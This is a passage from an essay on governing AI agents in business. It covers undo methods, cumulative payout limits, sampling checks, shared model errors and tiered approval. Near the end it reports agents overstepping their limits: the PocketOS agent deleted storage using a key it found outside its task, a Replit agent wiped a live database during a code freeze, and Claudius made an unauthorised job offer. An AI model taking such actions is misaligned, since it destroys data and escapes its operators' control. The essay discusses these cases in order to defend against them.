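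*POLAR* (2026) describes how another system, SagaLLM, plans compensating actions in advance and runs them in reverse order if the task fails. If an agent has booked a flight and a hotel but can't get a conference ticket, it cancels the hotel and then the flight. *POLAR* itself works out the recovery steps before a person approves the action. This is useful to a manager asked to approve deleting records, because the decision depends on whether they can be restored.

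Several things can go wrong with an undo:

- *The compensating action may not exist.* *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that a system called Planarian, which restores local files and replays compensating actions for everything else, depends on those actions existing and succeeding. A non-refundable ticket has none.
- *The agent may act twice.* If the connection fails just after the agent sends a payment, it doesn't know whether the payment went through. Trying again is safe only with evidence that it didn't, or if the receiving system recognises duplicates. After a rollback, the agent may also word its request slightly differently, and the receiving system may then treat it as a new one.
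- *The agent's notes may be out of date.* According to *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026), an agent can still have a record of something that the rollback has undone. It might then tell a customer that her room is booked. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes a method that restores the agent's working notes together with the files and keeps a separate record of what it learned from the failed attempt.

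Researchers have tested some of these methods in experiments, but few agent systems include them. *Always-On Agents* (2026) surveyed 435 works on agents with lasting memory and found that only 27, or about 6%, had any way to roll something back. Methods for undoing an outside effect, such as a payment, were rarer still. These counts don't show how often an undo succeeds in a real company. A manager who puts a decision in a low tier because "the agent can undo it" should therefore have someone test the undo first, as a company tests a backup by restoring it.

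### How small errors add up

Suppose a new fault makes 1% of the kettle company's refunds wrong. At 20,000 refunds a day and $40 each, the company loses $8,000 a day. If nobody notices for 30 days, it loses $240,000, about as much as the wrong wire transfer in the earlier example, although each refund is too small to justify a review.

A cumulative limit can cap this loss only if the company applies it to the right total. The program legitimately pays out about $800,000 a day, so a daily limit has to be higher than that, and an extra $8,000 would not trigger it. If the fault makes the program pay some customers twice, the company can limit the total of second payments for the same order. With a limit of $10,000, the program would stop on the second day.

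Some faults leave no such trace, such as accepting photographs of kettles that aren't broken. To find these, the company has to check a random sample of refunds. If 1% of refunds are wrong, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one wrong refund. At $3 per check, a daily sample of that size costs $900, much less than the fault does.

Neither limit helps if the program wrongly refuses refunds. At the same error rate, 6,000 customers would each lose $40 over the month, and the company's accounts would look slightly better than usual. The sample should therefore include refusals.

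The effects of separate decisions can also add up when the decisions depend on the same mistake. IMDA gives the example of an agent that invents a stock figure, which later steps use to order too much or too little. If the invented figure is zero kettles, the agent may order 5,000 more, raise the price and schedule extra staff to unload them. Each decision is reasonable given the false figure and could pass its own check, but counting the kettles in the warehouse would prevent all three errors.

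Terminal 3, a data company described in IMDA's framework, uses a cumulative limit for an agent that runs its payroll. Before each monthly run, the human resources director sets a ceiling for the whole transfer, equal to base salaries plus a margin, and secure hardware blocks anything above it. The agent could still pay one employee's salary to another without changing the total, so the company also has to check the account details.

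### Whether the logic carries over

The case for using aviation's and finance's methods is strongest for routine operations. Refunds, stock orders and payroll resemble payments because there are many of them, they are alike, and the company can measure the harm from errors in money. Limits stop the largest errors, holds give people time to find others, and logs let the company trace everyone affected. After discovering the duplicate refunds, for example, it could list every customer who got one. Project Vend's price checks and PocketOS's restored data also suggest that ordinary controls can help with agents.

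But management has far less data on failures than aviation, and its agents have broader jobs. A collision-avoidance system only shows a pilot how fast to climb or descend, while an agent with a browser and a company card can do almost anything a person can do online. Companies can collect data quickly on frequent decisions. Checking 300 refunds a day gives 9,000 cases in a month. They can also narrow an agent's job. A private bank owned by OCBC, another company in IMDA's framework, uses agents to extract information from documents and draft memos on where clients' wealth came from. The agents start only when a set procedure calls on them, and people make the decisions. Neither approach works for a plant closure. A company may close one plant in 20 years, so it can't learn the error rate of its software or its board.

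Management outcomes are also slow and ambiguous. A bank knows within days that a payment went to the wrong account. If a shop cuts its prices and sales rise, it may not find out for a year whether it has won new customers or taught its existing ones to wait for discounts. Companies usually deal with this by running a trial, for example by changing the price in ten shops and comparing them with ten similar shops where it stayed the same. Trials help with prices and shift patterns, but not with decisions that a company can make only once, and experimenting with dismissals would be hard to justify. People who make these decisions without AI have the same problem, so slow outcomes are a reason to be modest about human judgement as well as the AI's.

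When many managers use the same model, they repeat its errors. If 50 shop managers each have a 2% chance of misjudging Christmas demand, on average one will get it wrong each year. If all 50 follow one model with the same 2% chance, on average every shop will get it wrong one year in 50, and none will in the other years. The average loss is the same, but a company can survive one badly stocked shop more easily than 50. A shared error is easier to find, though, and can be fixed once instead of manager by manager. The company can keep this benefit and reduce the danger by introducing a new model in a few shops first. It should also base its checks on something other than the model, given how badly one copy of Claude supervised another in Project Vend.

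Advice can also settle a decision that a person formally makes. If a manager has to lay off three of 20 people and receives a ranking, they will find it hard to consider the 17 people above the bottom three with an open mind. The ranking also makes a convenient excuse if someone later asks why those three were chosen. Keeping layoffs in the top tier then achieves little. The company can apply the tier to the advice as well as to the final decision, so that the software supplies sales figures or project records but no ranking. It can also ask managers to write down their own assessment first. Both take time, and a manager in a hurry can still paste the records into a chatbot and ask for a ranking. Judging by the survey figures on layoffs, many already do something similar.

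The most serious objection is that sorting decisions into tiers does little good if an agent can exceed its authority, and some agents have. Claudius offered someone a job, and the PocketOS agent deleted storage that nobody had asked it to touch. Fortune (2025) reported that in July 2025 an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database during a "code freeze", when nobody was supposed to change anything. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives.

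The best reply is to enforce the tiers by limiting what the agent can access, instead of by instructing it. IMDA advises companies to block a tool rather than tell the agent not to use it, and Claudius couldn't overspend with suppliers because it had no means of paying them. A key limited to the test project would have prevented the PocketOS deletion. This approach works for every system the company knows the agent can reach. But PocketOS's agent found its key in a file unrelated to its task, so a company also has to search for keys its employees have left where the agent can find them.
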